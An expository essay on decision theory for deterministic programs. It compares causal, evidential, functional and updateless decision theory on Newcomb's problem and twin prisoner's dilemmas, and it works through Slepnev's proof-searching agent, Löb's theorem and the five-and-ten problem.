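The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Every route has a length whether or not an algorithm considers it, so we can measure how close an algorithm comes to the best possible answer. Another commenter on the 2010 post had hoped for a similar standard in decision theory, but found that in Slepnev's model the meaning of "what would happen if I did X" depends on the algorithm that makes the decision. A completed world program has only one output, and its code doesn't specify which other numbers to compare it with.

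Slepnev's suggestion of trying different versions of agent() works for world(), because a new definition changes both calls at once. It is less helpful for world2(). Suppose agent() and agent2() both return 1, giving a payoff of 1,000,000. If a programmer replaces agent() with a program that returns 2 and leaves agent2() alone, the payoff rises to 1,001,000, and two-boxing appears to be best. If the programmer replaces both, the payoff falls to 1,000. The second comparison keeps the predictor accurate, but the programmer must already know that agent2() has to change whenever agent() does. A general definition of "best" would have to include that information.

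The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds the same gap in functional decision theory, a successor to UDT from Yudkowsky and Soares. An agent following that theory supposes that its algorithm returns something it doesn't return, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate the probabilities of outcomes under such an impossible supposition. Schwarz asks why the supposition has to be impossible, since an agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act, and some possible agents are of that kind. This would avoid the contradiction, though one would presumably still need a rule for whether agent2() changes too. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no suitable formal method when they wrote, and they doubted whether a satisfactory general one exists.

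Slepnev's 2011 post defines "optimal" relative to a formal system, so that the best action is the one the system proves to be best, if there is one. This definition doesn't cover world programs about which the system proves too little. In the comments, Slepnev wrote that nobody knew how to "factor" one program by another, that is, how to take the code of a world and the code of an agent and find everything in the world's code that corresponds to the agent. Slepnev explained that the aim at that stage was to "define mathematically what optimization means in the first place", and not yet to build a good optimiser.

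## Treating the decision as causally isolated

world3() takes the agent's action as an argument and gets the prediction from agent2(), so one can change the action without changing the prediction. Causal decision theory separates the two in the same way, but on principle, using the causal intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised.

### Causal interventions

A causal model has an equation for each variable that gives its value in terms of its causes. In world2(), where agent2() is a separate program that always returns the same number as agent(), the equations are:

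```
prediction := agent2()
action := agent()
opaque := 0 if prediction == 2 else 1000000
clear := 1000 if action == 2 else 0
payoff := opaque + clear
```

To find the effect of returning 1, we delete the equation for the action and write 1 wherever the action appears in the other equations, as Sjölander describes. This cuts the action off from its causes, in this case the code of agent(). We then recalculate the clear box and the payoff, which depend on the action. The prediction and the opaque box keep their values because their equations don't contain the action. The remaining equations are those of world3(1).

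This is often the right way to reason. In a common version of the smoking lesion problem, which Sjölander uses as a running example, a lesion makes people fond of smoking and gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Smokers get cancer more often, so smoking is evidence of a higher cancer risk. But intervening on smoking doesn't change whether a person has the lesion, so CDT recommends smoking to anyone who enjoys it, whereas the standard form of EDT recommends abstaining.

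Intervening on the action in world2() gives the same expected payoffs as in the original problem. If the agent assigns probability p to agent2() returning 1, setting the action to 1 has an expected payoff of 1,000,000p, and setting it to 2 has an expected payoff 1,000 higher. A CDT agent therefore returns 2. Since agent2() then also returns 2, world2() returns 1,000.

A CDT agent that understands its own reasoning will expect this, so its p will be close to 0. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) imagine stopping such an agent as it leaves with its $1,000 and asking what would have happened if it had taken one box. The agent assumes the box would still have been empty, so it answers that it would have left with nothing. But world2() never returns 0, whichever number the two programs share.

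### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The same calculation arises without boxes or a predictor. In a prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners must each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the twin version, the other prisoner is an exact copy. With the payoffs that Soares and Fallenstein use, the program is:

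```
def twins():
    payoff = {("C", "C"): 2, ("C", "D"): 0,
              ("D", "C"): 3, ("D", "D"): 1}
    return payoff[agent(), agent2()]
```

Here agent2() has the same code as agent() under another name, and the program returns the first prisoner's payoff. Let p be the probability the first prisoner assigns to the twin cooperating. Intervening on the first prisoner's action does not change p, so cooperating has an expected payoff of 2p and defecting has an expected payoff of 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. A CDT agent therefore defects, and so does its twin. Each gets 1, although mutual cooperation would have given each 2.

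The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that this dilemma and Newcomb's problem have the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares make the match exact by using the four payoffs from Newcomb's problem: $1,000,000 each for mutual cooperation, $1,000 each for mutual defection, $1,001,000 for a lone defector and nothing for a lone cooperator. The twin version is harder to dismiss as rigged because nobody in it hands out rewards for being a certain kind of person.

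The same problem arises with an imperfect copy. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent guaranteed to make the same choice as the agent 90% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. Agents who cooperate with this opponent average a payoff of 1.8, and agents who defect average 1.2. The causal calculation still gives defection an advantage of 1. Lewis and several other leading causal decision theorists hold that defecting against one's own copy is rational.

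### Does the calculation misdescribe the program?

Critics of CDT say that it evaluates situations the program cannot produce. For world2(), one can set out their argument as follows.

1. The programs agent() and agent2() take no input and use no randomness, so each has exactly one output.
2. The two outputs are equal, and the agent can establish this before it decides.
3. So the action is never 2 when the prediction is 1, and never 1 when the prediction is 2.
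4. An agent should judge an option only by outcomes that could accompany it.
5. The causal calculation gives two-boxing a probability p of yielding 1,001,000 and one-boxing a probability 1 − p of yielding 0. Premise 3 rules out both outcomes.

If one discards those outcomes, the agent has to choose between 1,000,000 and 1,000, and it should return 1.

The first two premises are part of the problem's setup, the third follows from them, and the fifth is arithmetic. A defender of CDT should object to the fourth, because it is hard to say what "could" means there. If the agent is in fact going to return 2, it is just as impossible for both programs to return 1 as it is for their outputs to differ. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that an agent following their own theory must also imagine impossibilities. The argument therefore needs a reason to hold the equality of the outputs fixed and let the prediction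 vary, when CDT does the reverse.

The best reason to treat the equality between the agent's output and the prediction as settled is probably that the agent knows about it from the start. The agent doesn't know its output or the prediction until it finishes reasoning, so it has no comparable reason to treat either as settled. Causal theorists also have a reason for their view, since people deliberate in order to bring things about, and returning 1 doesn't bring about the prediction.

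In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz rejects the charge of impossibility. Schwarz argues that someone who considers taking one box imagines a situation in which their decision procedure recommends one box and they follow it, which is not contradictory if the predictor has made a mistake. This is a good answer for humans facing a fallible predictor, the version most philosophers discuss. It doesn't work for world2(), where a mistaken agent2() would contradict the second premise.

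Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that interventions can lead an agent to act against its own beliefs. In an old story, a man meets Death in Damascus, flees to Aleppo, and finds Death waiting for him there. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death has perfectly predicted where the agent will be tomorrow. Survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing costs $1,000. A CDT agent that expects to stay thinks Death will be in Damascus and would rather flee, but once it expects to flee, it would rather stay. The philosopher James Joyce has proposed that the agent should settle on a probability of staying at which the two options look equally good. Here that probability is 50.05%, and each option appears to be worth $499,500.

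The agent knows that it is going to die in either city. Someone then offers to sell it, for $1, a truly random coin that Death cannot predict. Letting the coin decide really would give the agent a 50% chance of survival. But the causal calculation also values tossing the coin at $499,500, so the agent refuses to buy it. Schwarz replies that most causal theorists don't accept that CDT gets cases like this wrong. Still, refusing the coin seems harder to defend than two-boxing. A two-boxer can say that one-boxers were lucky to find a full box, but agents who buy the coin start in the same position as those who refuse it.

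### Which call is the agent in?

In Slepnev's original world(), both the prediction and the choice come from calls to agent(). Because agent() takes no input, an agent cannot tell while reasoning which of the two calls it is in. A causal reasoner can account for this uncertainty without giving up interventions.

Let q be the agent's probability that it is in the predictor's call. If it is, returning 1 instead of 2 fills the opaque box and raises the payoff by 1,000,000. If it is in the other call, returning 1 instead of 2 gives up the clear box and lowers the payoff by 1,000. Both differences are the same whatever the other call returns, so the agent can hold that call fixed, as CDT requires. Returning 1 is better when

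```
1,000,000 × q > 1,000 × (1 − q)
```

which holds whenever q is greater than 1/1001. An agent that regards the two calls as equally likely is well above this threshold. For that case, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate that one-boxing is worth $499,500 more than two-boxing.

The idea goes back to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005) starts from the fact that a person can base the choice on anything. Someone in front of the boxes might remember a summer camp, a counsellor's name and a candy bar, count the letters, and take one box because the total is odd. To foresee this choice, a predictor must be able to foresee everything else about the person too. Aaronson concludes that it must be running a copy of them, so they can't tell whether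 they are the original or the copy. Neal published a similar argument in 2006. Aaronson returned to his own argument in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), calling it the only justification for one-boxing that made sense to him, since a simulated person's decision affects the predictor in an ordinary causal way.

In a 2012 LessWrong discussion of how CDT would handle world programs, one contributor pointed out that even a CDT agent will one-box if both calls go to the same function. To restore the disagreement, the programmer has to give the second function a different name, even if its code is identical. The CDT agent then treats the second function as part of the outside world and assigns a probability to its output.

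The derivation assumes that an agent in the predictor's call cares about the payoff in the real game. Neal considers a simulated person who doesn't, since they will probably stop existing soon after choosing and their choice makes no difference to them. Someone with these preferences should decide as though they were the original, so CDT recommends two boxes again. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in a being that thinks almost exactly like the original and can never rule out being the original. Neal also doubts that it is coherent, because people change from minute to minute, and the same attitude would leave them indifferent to their future selves.

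But this kind of selfishness doesn't seem incoherent, and decision theories usually take an agent's preferences as given. The argument therefore shows only that CDT one-boxes for agents with suitable preferences. The assumption is harmless for Slepnev's agent, because both calls run the same code and so have the same goal of making the number that world() returns as large as possible.

The difference matters more in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both calls in twins() go to agent(), and both prisoners care only about the first prisoner's payoff. Defecting in the first call raises that payoff by 1, while defecting in the second lowers it by 2, whatever the first prisoner does. Cooperation is therefore better when the probability of being in the second call exceeds 1/3, and an agent that is evenly uncertain will cooperate. But prisoners normally care about their own payoffs. In that case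 an agent gains 1 by defecting whichever prisoner it is, so uncertainty about which one it is gives it no reason to cooperate.

### Predictors that do not run the agent

A reader of Aaronson's post objected that the predictor might not need a complete simulation to forecast one choice. Aaronson replied that the choice can depend on any memory or feeling, so a shortcut would sometimes fail. That reply works for people who base their choice on something arbitrary, such as a count of letters, but most people presumably don't. The same reader added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, a predictor could check whether a person knew and accepted it. Most people would then take one box, the predictor would fill the box for them, and taking both would look best again.

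Programs make the objection more precise. In world2(), agent2() could be a short program that someone has proved to return the same number as agent(), or a program that searches for a proof about agent()'s code without running it. An agent that can read this code knows that it isn't in the predictor's call. Its q is 0, so CDT recommends returning 2, and world2() returns 1,000. The payoffs and the accuracy of the prediction are the same as in world(), and only the predictor's method has changed.

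Neal recommends two-boxing against a predictor that sorts people into categories, but accepts that the answer should depend on how the predictor works. Neal would also two-box against a simulation that had no conscious experience, because people know that they are conscious.

Cooper and colleagues explore extending the argument to predictors that don't run the agent. They suggest that whether an agent should identify with something might depend only on how that thing behaves. If the prediction is sure to match the agent's action, the agent could then think it might be the prediction, even if the predictor simulates nobody.

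A coin toss can model a predictor that is right 75% of the time. On heads, the predictor decides at random whether to fill the box. On tails, it simulates the agent and acts on the result. The agent therefore runs once on heads and twice on tails, and philosophers disagree about how to assign probabilities here. If the agent gives heads and tails equal weight and splits the weight for tails equally between its two runs, it assigns a probability of 1/4 to being the simulation. If it gives all three runs equal weight, it assigns 1/3. Both figures are far above the threshold of 1/1001, so the agent takes one box.

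They then extend the method to predictors whose behaviour depends on the probability with which the agent chooses each action. They prove that if this dependence is smooth enough, one can assign the agent beliefs about where it is such that CDT permits the policy the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance, though CDT may permit other policies too. When a tiny change in the agent's probabilities can make the predictor's behaviour change abruptly, in some cases no reasonable assignment of beliefs always works.

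The drawback is that the simulations are now imaginary. An agent that is weighing arguments has good evidence that it isn't a three-line program that weighs none. If it still treats that program's output as possibly its own choice, it has in effect accepted that its output matters wherever something mirrors it, which critics of CDT would prefer to say directly.

### Intervening on the function

Functional decision theory (FDT) keeps the intervention but applies it to the output of the agent's decision function, a mathematical object that several physical systems can compute. Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose FDT, compare an accurate predictor and an agent to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither calculator affects the other, but if one shows 7,336, so will the other, because both depend on the same sum.

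For world2(), this means replacing the first two equations:

```
output := the value of the agent's decision function
prediction := output
action := output
```

An intervention now deletes the first of these lines and sets the output to 1 or 2, which determines both the prediction and the action. Setting the output to 1 gives 1,000,000 and setting it to 2 gives 1,000, so the agent returns 1. If the predictor is instead right 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

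FDT agrees with EDT that the agent should one-box, but disagrees with it about the smoking lesion, where FDT recommends smoking. The lesion doesn't result from computing the agent's decision function, so it isn't downstream of that function's output, and intervening on the output doesn't change whether the agent has the lesion.

Such a model is a "logical graph", a kind of diagram that Soares and Fallenstein compare with proof search. They identify two obstacles to turning logical graphs into a general method.

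The first task is to find out where the arrows from the agent's algorithm go. This requires recognising disguised copies of the algorithm and distinguishing algorithms in general from the physical processes that carry them out. Pearl worked out how to infer the arrows for ordinary causes from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares have no such method for logical dependence and regard finding one as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Their formal definition takes a finished graph as one of its inputs. Whoever draws the graph for world2() has therefore already decided that the prediction depends on the algorithm's output, which causal theorists dispute.

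The second obstacle is working out what else changes when the agent's output changes. Suppose agent() in fact returns 2, and we want to know what would happen if it returned 1. A program that returns 3 minus agent()'s output should then return 2 instead of 1. Soares and Fallenstein know of no rule for a program that never mentions agent() but reaches its answer through some of the same calculations, or for another agent that acts on a rough model of this one. The fact that agent() returns 2 follows from its code and the laws of arithmetic, so supposing otherwise means giving up some step in that derivation, and other programs may rely on the same step.

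Schwarz argues that when mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT's suppositions worked that way, supposing that the function recommends two boxes would imply that the opaque box is empty, that it contains a million, and that it contains a round square. An agent who blocked the unwanted conclusions while remaining certain of the axioms of arithmetic would have incoherent probabilities, because those axioms imply that the supposition is false.

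Yudkowsky and Soares answer that mathematicians reason comfortably about open conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation is presumably contradictory, and that people are fairly good at thinking about those who predict them. They also consider avoiding impossible suppositions by having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different decision function. That supposition is possible, but the predictor has studied the function the agent really uses. To keep the forecast accurate, the agent would have to imagine that everyone who predicts the old function gets answers that fit the new one, which is again an impossible supposition.

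### What a higher payoff proves

The main evidence for FDT is that its followers end up with more money. Causal theorists reply that this doesn't show they chose well. A one-boxer who finds a full box had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and took the smaller amount. A two-boxer who finds an empty box had a choice between nothing and $1,000, and took the larger. On this view the predictor gives better options to people who are going to choose badly, and a rational person can only make the best of the options on offer. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that problems can reward bad reasoning. A predictor might, for instance, pay only those who always pick the first option in alphabetical order. But they argue that Newcomb's predictor is different, because it responds to the choice and not to the method behind it. (Problems rigged against one particular algorithm raise further questions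 about fairness.)

Sjölander complains that people on both sides say one theory performs better without defining good performance. Schwarz shows that the definition can change which theory does better. Suppose that both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. A CDT agent takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000. An FDT agent takes only the million, because if its function's output were to take both, the predictor would probably have left that box empty. CDT agents therefore do better among agents who see a full box, but FDT agents do better among all agents who enter the game, since they nearly always find the box full.

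Schwarz gives blackmail as another example. A person can escape ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are less likely to receive such demands. Schwarz considers this insane, since the person has already received the demand, but concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

A reader of Schwarz's post objected that with a perfect predictor, the cases where CDT does better never happen, because no CDT agent would see a full box. Schwarz answered that the examples were about predictors that are very reliable but not perfect. The reader's objection holds in world2(), where the prediction always matches the agent's choice.

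In another of Schwarz's cases, FDT does worse than CDT by the payoff test. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that they would make his life miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children, and he has a worse life than a CDT agent in his position. The example depends on FDT considering what it recommends to everyone who follows it, including people who chose long ago.

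Schwarz also points out that an engineer could get many of the benefits of FDT by changing what agents want. If each twin cares as much about the other's prison sentence as about its own, a CDT agent has no reason to betray its copy. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay a blackmailer. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

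### Before and after the copy

Soares and Fallenstein describe a causal decision theory (CDT) agent that can rewrite its own program and is about to face a copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. Rewriting itself to cooperate before it is copied would cause the copy to cooperate too, raising the agent's payoff from 1 to 2, so CDT recommends the change. If the agent can first rewrite itself only after it is copied, CDT recommends leaving the program alone, because changing one copy has no effect on the other.

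If someone will produce agent2() by translating agent(), CDT advises the programmer to write an agent() that returns 1. If agent2() already exists and returns 1, and the programmer can still edit agent() alone, everyone should agree that the programmer should make agent() return 2. The payoff will be 1,001,000 because the edit breaks the match between the two programs. An agent that is only running its code can't make such an edit, so whatever it concludes, agent2() returns the same number as agent().

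The code of world2() doesn't show which program came first. If the two programs match, the payoff is 1,000,000 when both return 1 and 1,000 when both return 2. But the code leaves open whether an agent that starts reasoning after the copying should regard the prediction as beyond its control. Some causal theorists accept that a rational agent would have paid beforehand to bind itself to an act that would be irrational later. Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory is unlikely to be the correct account of rational choice if, by its own standards, its followers should abandon it at the first opportunity.

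## How an agent can choose by proving things about itself

Functional decision theory needs a rule for what else changes when the agent's output changes, and nobody has found a general one. Slepnev's agent works without such a rule. Its possible outputs appear only in the "if" half of a sentence, and the consequences of an output are whatever PA can derive from that half.

### Slepnev's algorithm

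*What a reduction of “could” could look like* describes the algorithm in a few sentences. With the proof checker left out, it looks roughly like this in code:

```
def agent():
    best_action, best_payoff = 2, None
    for text in all_texts_up_to(LIMIT):
        if text is a valid proof of "agent() == a implies world() == u":
            if best_payoff is None or u > best_payoff:
                best_action, best_payoff = a, u
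    return best_action
```

agent() always finishes because it checks only texts up to length LIMIT, a fixed, very large number. There are finitely many such texts, and each takes a finite time to check. agent() searches for proofs about the source code of world() without running it, so two identical agents don't call each other forever, as a reader of the post worried they would.

The post doesn't specify what the agent does if it finds no proofs. Slepnev suggested in the comments that it could return a random action or zero. The version above returns 2 in that case, so if it takes one box in Newcomb's problem, it can't be doing so by default.

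### Running it on Newcomb's problem

In the four-line world(), the search soon comes across a proof that runs as follows.

1. Suppose that agent() returns 1.
2. Then the test "agent() == 2" in the first line fails, so the opaque box gets 1,000,000.
3. The same test fails in the second line, so the clear box adds 0.
4. So world() returns 1,000,000.

This proves "agent() == 1 implies world() == 1000000". Assuming instead that agent() returns 2, the same steps give a total of 1,000. Both proofs are longer when written out in PA, because they have to encode programs as numbers. Neither proof uses the code inside agent(), only the fact that both calls return the same number.

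When the search ends, the agent compares the two payoffs and returns 1. The sentence about returning 2 therefore has a false premise, but this doesn't affect what the agent receives. If PA is sound, the sentence with the largest payoff is true. The agent makes that sentence's premise true by returning the action it mentions, so its conclusion is also true, and the agent always receives the largest payoff it found.

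The agent would return 2, taking both boxes, if the search also found a proof that doing so yields some huge payoff. But world() would then return 1,000, even though PA had proved that it returns something else. So if PA is consistent and LIMIT leaves room for the two short proofs, the agent takes one box.

One commenter pointed out a limit to this reasoning. Suppose that in some other world the search finds a payoff of 5 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2. The agent will return 2 and receive 1,000. But nothing so far shows that it would have received 5 by returning 1, or explains what that claim means beyond the existence of the proof.

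### Why the untaken action looks possible

A partial answer is that the agent normally finds only one payoff for the action it doesn't take. If that action also has a straightforward proof, like the one for two-boxing, the agent finds only the payoff in that proof. Another commenter spelled out the argument, roughly as follows. Let x be the action that agent() returns and y the other action.

1. The search finds at most one payoff for x. PA can prove that agent() returns x by tracing the entire run, so if it also proved two different payoffs for x, it would be inconsistent.
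2. Suppose the search finds two different payoffs for y. Together they show that returning y would make world() equal to two numbers at once, so PA can prove that agent() does not return y.
3. From there, PA can prove "agent() == y implies world() == u" for every number u, including numbers larger than the payoff for x.
4. At least one of these further proofs is short enough for the search to reach. (This is the assumption about search length.)
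5. The largest payoff found therefore belongs to y, so agent() returns y.
6. But agent() returns x, so the search cannot have found two payoffs for y.

The assumption in step 4 is reasonable when the two proofs in step 2 are much shorter than LIMIT, because the extra reasoning takes only a few lines. It can fail when one of the proofs barely fits, because the agent might then find a second payoff for y and have no room left to derive a larger one. This wouldn't affect the earlier argument for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, which didn't use step 4.

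One of the agent's two options is logically impossible, but even with complete access to its own code, the agent doesn't find the contradiction unless it gets close to the limit of its proof search. *Controlling Constant Programs* uses this to explain why a deterministic agent's options look like possible worlds. A one-boxing agent proves that two-boxing would yield 1,000, and as far as it can tell, this describes a coherent situation.

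### Moral arguments

Nesov's name for the kind of proof that settles a decision is a "moral argument". It is a proved statement that gives the agent a reason to act. For world2(), where a separate program makes the prediction, one such statement is:

```
(agent() == 1 implies world2() == 1000000) and
(agent() == 2 implies world2() == 1000)
```

Proving this in PA requires one more fact than the proof for world() did, namely that agent2() returns the same number as agent(). Once the agent has the proof, it is justified in returning 1.

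The statement doesn't imply that agent() returns 1. A reader of Nesov's post assumed that the agent had an axiom for drawing this conclusion, but Nesov replied that it doesn't need one. The program is written to act on the pair it has proved, just as a thermostat switches on the heating without deducing that it will.

A commenter on Slepnev's post proposed adding such an axiom to write the agent's goal into its theory: if one action implies a higher payoff than another, the agent doesn't take the other. In Newcomb's problem, this gives "the agent does not return 2". But then "if the agent returns 2, the payoff is a billion" is also a theorem, because its premise is false. A billion is more than a million, so by the same axiom the agent doesn't return 1 either, and the theory is inconsistent.

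Proofs in PA can also use the agent's rule, since it is in the agent's source code. But the code acts on proofs the search has found, while the proposed axiom applies to any true conditional. As the exchange shows, once the agent's choice is settled, true conditionals about the other action are useless.

### Why the agent can't foresee its choice

Suppose the search found a proof, well under the maximum length, that agent() returns 1. It would soon also prove that agent() does not return 2, and from that, that returning 2 yields a billion. The agent would then return 2, contradicting the first proof. So if PA is consistent, the agent can't prove which action it will take, except perhaps with a proof close to the maximum length.

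One reader asked why the agent couldn't follow the argument for one-boxing given above, conclude that it won't return 2, and so run into trouble. The reader then realized that the argument assumes PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. So PA can't rule out by short arguments that the search will find a higher payoff for two-boxing.

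An outside observer who assumes that PA is consistent can easily predict the agent. PA can also prove that agent() returns 1, by following the search through every text up to the limit, but that proof is far too long for the search to include. The agent therefore doesn't know its own choice because it is the one running the limited search, even though it has complete information about the code.

### Trying outcomes from best to worst

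The procedure that Soares and Fallenstein published in 2015, which receives the descriptions of a world and an agent as arguments, needs no length limit and doesn't have to collect payoffs before comparing them. It works through a list of possible outcomes, sorted from best to worst, and a list of actions:

```
def UDT(world, agent):
    for outcome in outcomes:          # best first
        for action in actions:
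            if PA proves "agent() == action implies world() == outcome":
                return action
    return the first action in alphabetical order
```

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the outcomes are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the actions are C (cooperate) and D (defect). The procedure first looks for a proof that cooperating yields 3. It finds none, since cooperating against a twin yields 2. It also finds no proof that defecting yields 3, since defecting against a twin yields 1. It then moves on to the outcome 2, finds a proof that cooperating yields it, and returns C.

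It is not obvious that there is no proof for 3, because if PA could prove that the agent defects, it could also prove that cooperating yields 3, or anything else. Soares and Fallenstein show that this problem does not arise when the agent being examined is the procedure itself, applied to this same world and agent. The argument below assumes that PA is sound.

1. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take some action a.
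2. Then PA also proves that taking a yields the best outcome on the list, because the premise is false.
3. The procedure tries the best outcome first, so it returns either a or another action that PA has linked to the best outcome.
4. It can't return a, because PA has proved that it doesn't, and PA is sound.
5. So it returns the other action, and since PA is sound, that action really does yield the best outcome.

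So either the agent gets the best outcome on the list, or there is no action that PA proves it won't take. In the second case, no proof relies on a false premise of this kind, so the procedure goes down the list and returns the action with the best outcome that PA can prove.

The first possibility occurs in an example that Fallenstein gives in the comments on Slepnev's *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, and the example carries over to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the list contains only the two outcomes that can happen, 1,000,000 and 1,000, and the procedure tries action 1 first. It immediately finds the proof for 1,000,000 and returns 1. PA can verify this short run, so unlike in Slepnev's bounded search, PA proves what the agent will do. PA therefore proves that two-boxing would have yielded 1,000,000. This misdescribes two-boxing, but the agent loses nothing because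 it already gets the best outcome.

The order of the search is essential to the guarantee. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, considers agents that go through the possible payoffs of each action in a known order and keep the first one that PA proves. If the order has to be fixed before seeing the world, the agent can be sure of doing best only by starting every action's list with the highest payoff there is. (With other orders, a valid proof can lead the agent to a worse action.)

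### Judging another program

Slepnev warned in the original post that the method explains only what an agent could do itself, and would "fail miserably" if one agent used it to reason about another. An example from Soares and Fallenstein shows why. High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and their procedure may recommend Med for a program that always returns Low.

The program consists of a single instruction, so PA easily proves that it doesn't return Med, and therefore also proves "if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3." PA proves the corresponding sentence about High in the same way, and that sentence happens to match the payoff table. The procedure checks only whether a proof exists, so it can't distinguish the two sentences, and any right answer it gives is luck.

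Step 4 of the guarantee fails here because the procedure's answer has no effect on what the Low program does. The procedure can therefore return Med without contradiction, whereas if it were examining itself, returning an action that PA has ruled out would make PA wrong.

The same trouble can arise with a less simple program. Suppose a second copy of the procedure, using ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory), evaluates the agent that cooperates with its twin by searching for proofs in PA. ZFC is stronger than PA and proves that PA is sound, so the second copy can prove that the agent cooperates. It can then also prove that defecting would yield 3, so it wrongly selects defection as the best action because it can prove more about the agent.

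One could reply that the Low program has no options, so the question of its best action has no right answer. Soares and Fallenstein aren't sure it is meaningful to ask what would happen if a fixed program returned something else. But they wanted a definition of the best available action that would apply to any agent, and it troubled them that this one works only when an agent applies it to itself. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a later paper on functional decision theory, still lists an account of suppositions with impossible premises among the things the theory lacks.

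### Search, chance and unprovable payoffs

Slepnev called the 2010 algorithm "completely impractical". If proofs are strings of zeros and ones, there are 2ⁿ candidates of length n, so each extra symbol doubles the number to check. Slepnev estimated that a related puzzle, in which two programs cooperate, would need a proof about 10,000 symbols long. A reader guessed that a home computer could check every candidate up to about 50 symbols long, and a computer the size of the universe up to about 500.

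Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so Slepnev suggested that a more realistic agent might "listen" for proofs, for example by reading books on game theory. Such an agent depends on whoever selects the proofs, and cousin_it showed in 2012 that even a valid proof can mislead it.

The limit itself is also awkward. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev objected that it is a "magic constant" that one can't derive from the world program. Soares and Fallenstein avoid the limit, but their procedure has to detect when no proof of any length exists, which no ordinary program can do in general. They therefore use a halting oracle, an imagined device that determines whether any given program stops. They accept this because they are trying to define a good choice, not build a practical agent.

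For some simple worlds, one can work out what an agent with an oracle would do without having the oracle. Fallenstein explains how in *From halting oracles to modal logic*, using provability logic, which adds to ordinary logic a symbol □ for "PA proves that". Take an agent that returns 1 if PA proves "agent() == 1 implies world() == 1000000", and otherwise returns 2. Let P stand for "agent() returns 1". In Newcomb's problem the payoff is 1,000,000 exactly when P is true, so the agent's code amounts to

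```
P if and only if □(P implies P)
```

"P implies P" is a truth of logic, so PA proves it. P is therefore true, and the agent takes one box. An ordinary computer can do this kind of calculation for any world and agent describable in provability logic.

Both algorithms also have difficulty with chance, because they look for proofs that an action leads to one definite payoff. If the code gives the probabilities, the program can return the average payoff, as it does in the version of counterfactual mugging with a policy. A commenter on Slepnev's post about modal fixed points suggested searching for lower bounds, such as "this action yields at least 500 on average", which may be provable when the exact average is not.

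Neither approach helps when the agent is uncertain about the mathematics itself. One proposal in the comments on the 2010 post was to let the agent assume an unproved statement X, find the payoff that follows from X and an action, and give more weight to shorter assumptions. Slepnev pointed out that X could be the single word "false", from which every payoff follows.

Replacing proofs with probabilities creates a subtler problem. In one example, a world pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. A commenter imagined a faulty source of mathematical hunches that assigns 99% probability to the sentences "returning 1 implies a payoff of 1" and "returning 2 implies a payoff of 5". An agent that trusts it will return 2 and receive 5. Both sentences are then true, the first because its premise is false, so checking whether high-probability sentences turn out to be true would never reveal the fault.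 The proof-searching agent is safer here because it finds the straightforward proof that returning 1 yields 1,000.

Even in a world without chance, the agent can act only on what its formal system proves. If it finds no useful proof at all, it falls back on its default action. Soares and Fallenstein expect PA to be too weak in some worlds, particularly where other agents are searching for proofs about what this one will do. (A predictor that the agent can itself predict raises related problems.)

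PA can also fail to prove that an action has a payoff that almost nobody doubts. Suppose that action 1 pays 1,000,000 if PA is consistent and nothing otherwise, while action 2 always pays 1,000. Nearly every mathematician would choose action 1. Soares and Fallenstein's procedure, applied to itself with action 1 first on its list, finds no proof that action 1 pays 1,000,000, so it takes action 2 and gets 1,000.

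## Valid proofs that mislead the agent

An agent that relies on PA can lose money because PA proves too little. It can also lose money by acting on a valid proof. The standard example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about the money. *Embedded Agency* presents the problem as two programs, roughly as follows:

```
def universe():
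    return agent()

def agent():
    for text in all_texts_up_to(LIMIT):
        if text is a valid proof of
           "(agent() == 5 implies universe() == x) and
            (agent() == 10 implies universe() == y)"
           with x > y:
            return 5
    return 10
```

Here x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. The agent takes the $5 only if it can prove that doing so pays more. If LIMIT is large enough, the agent returns 5, because it finds a proof that taking the $5 yields 5 and taking the $10 yields 0. This is surprising because such a proof looks impossible, and without one the agent would return 10.

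The conditional that PA proved about the $10 is true, because the agent takes the $5 and so the premise is false. The proof is still spurious. The conditional holds only because the agent doesn't take the $10, and the agent doesn't take it because it found the proof.

So far this shows only that returning 5 is consistent. Löb's theorem rules out the seemingly consistent alternative in which no such proof exists and the agent returns 10.

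### Löb's theorem

The theorem is easier to see in a program from *AI cooperation in practice*, by Cousin it. Leaving out some further cases, it is:

```
def main():
    if PA proves "main() == 1" in at most n symbols:
        return 1
    return 0
```

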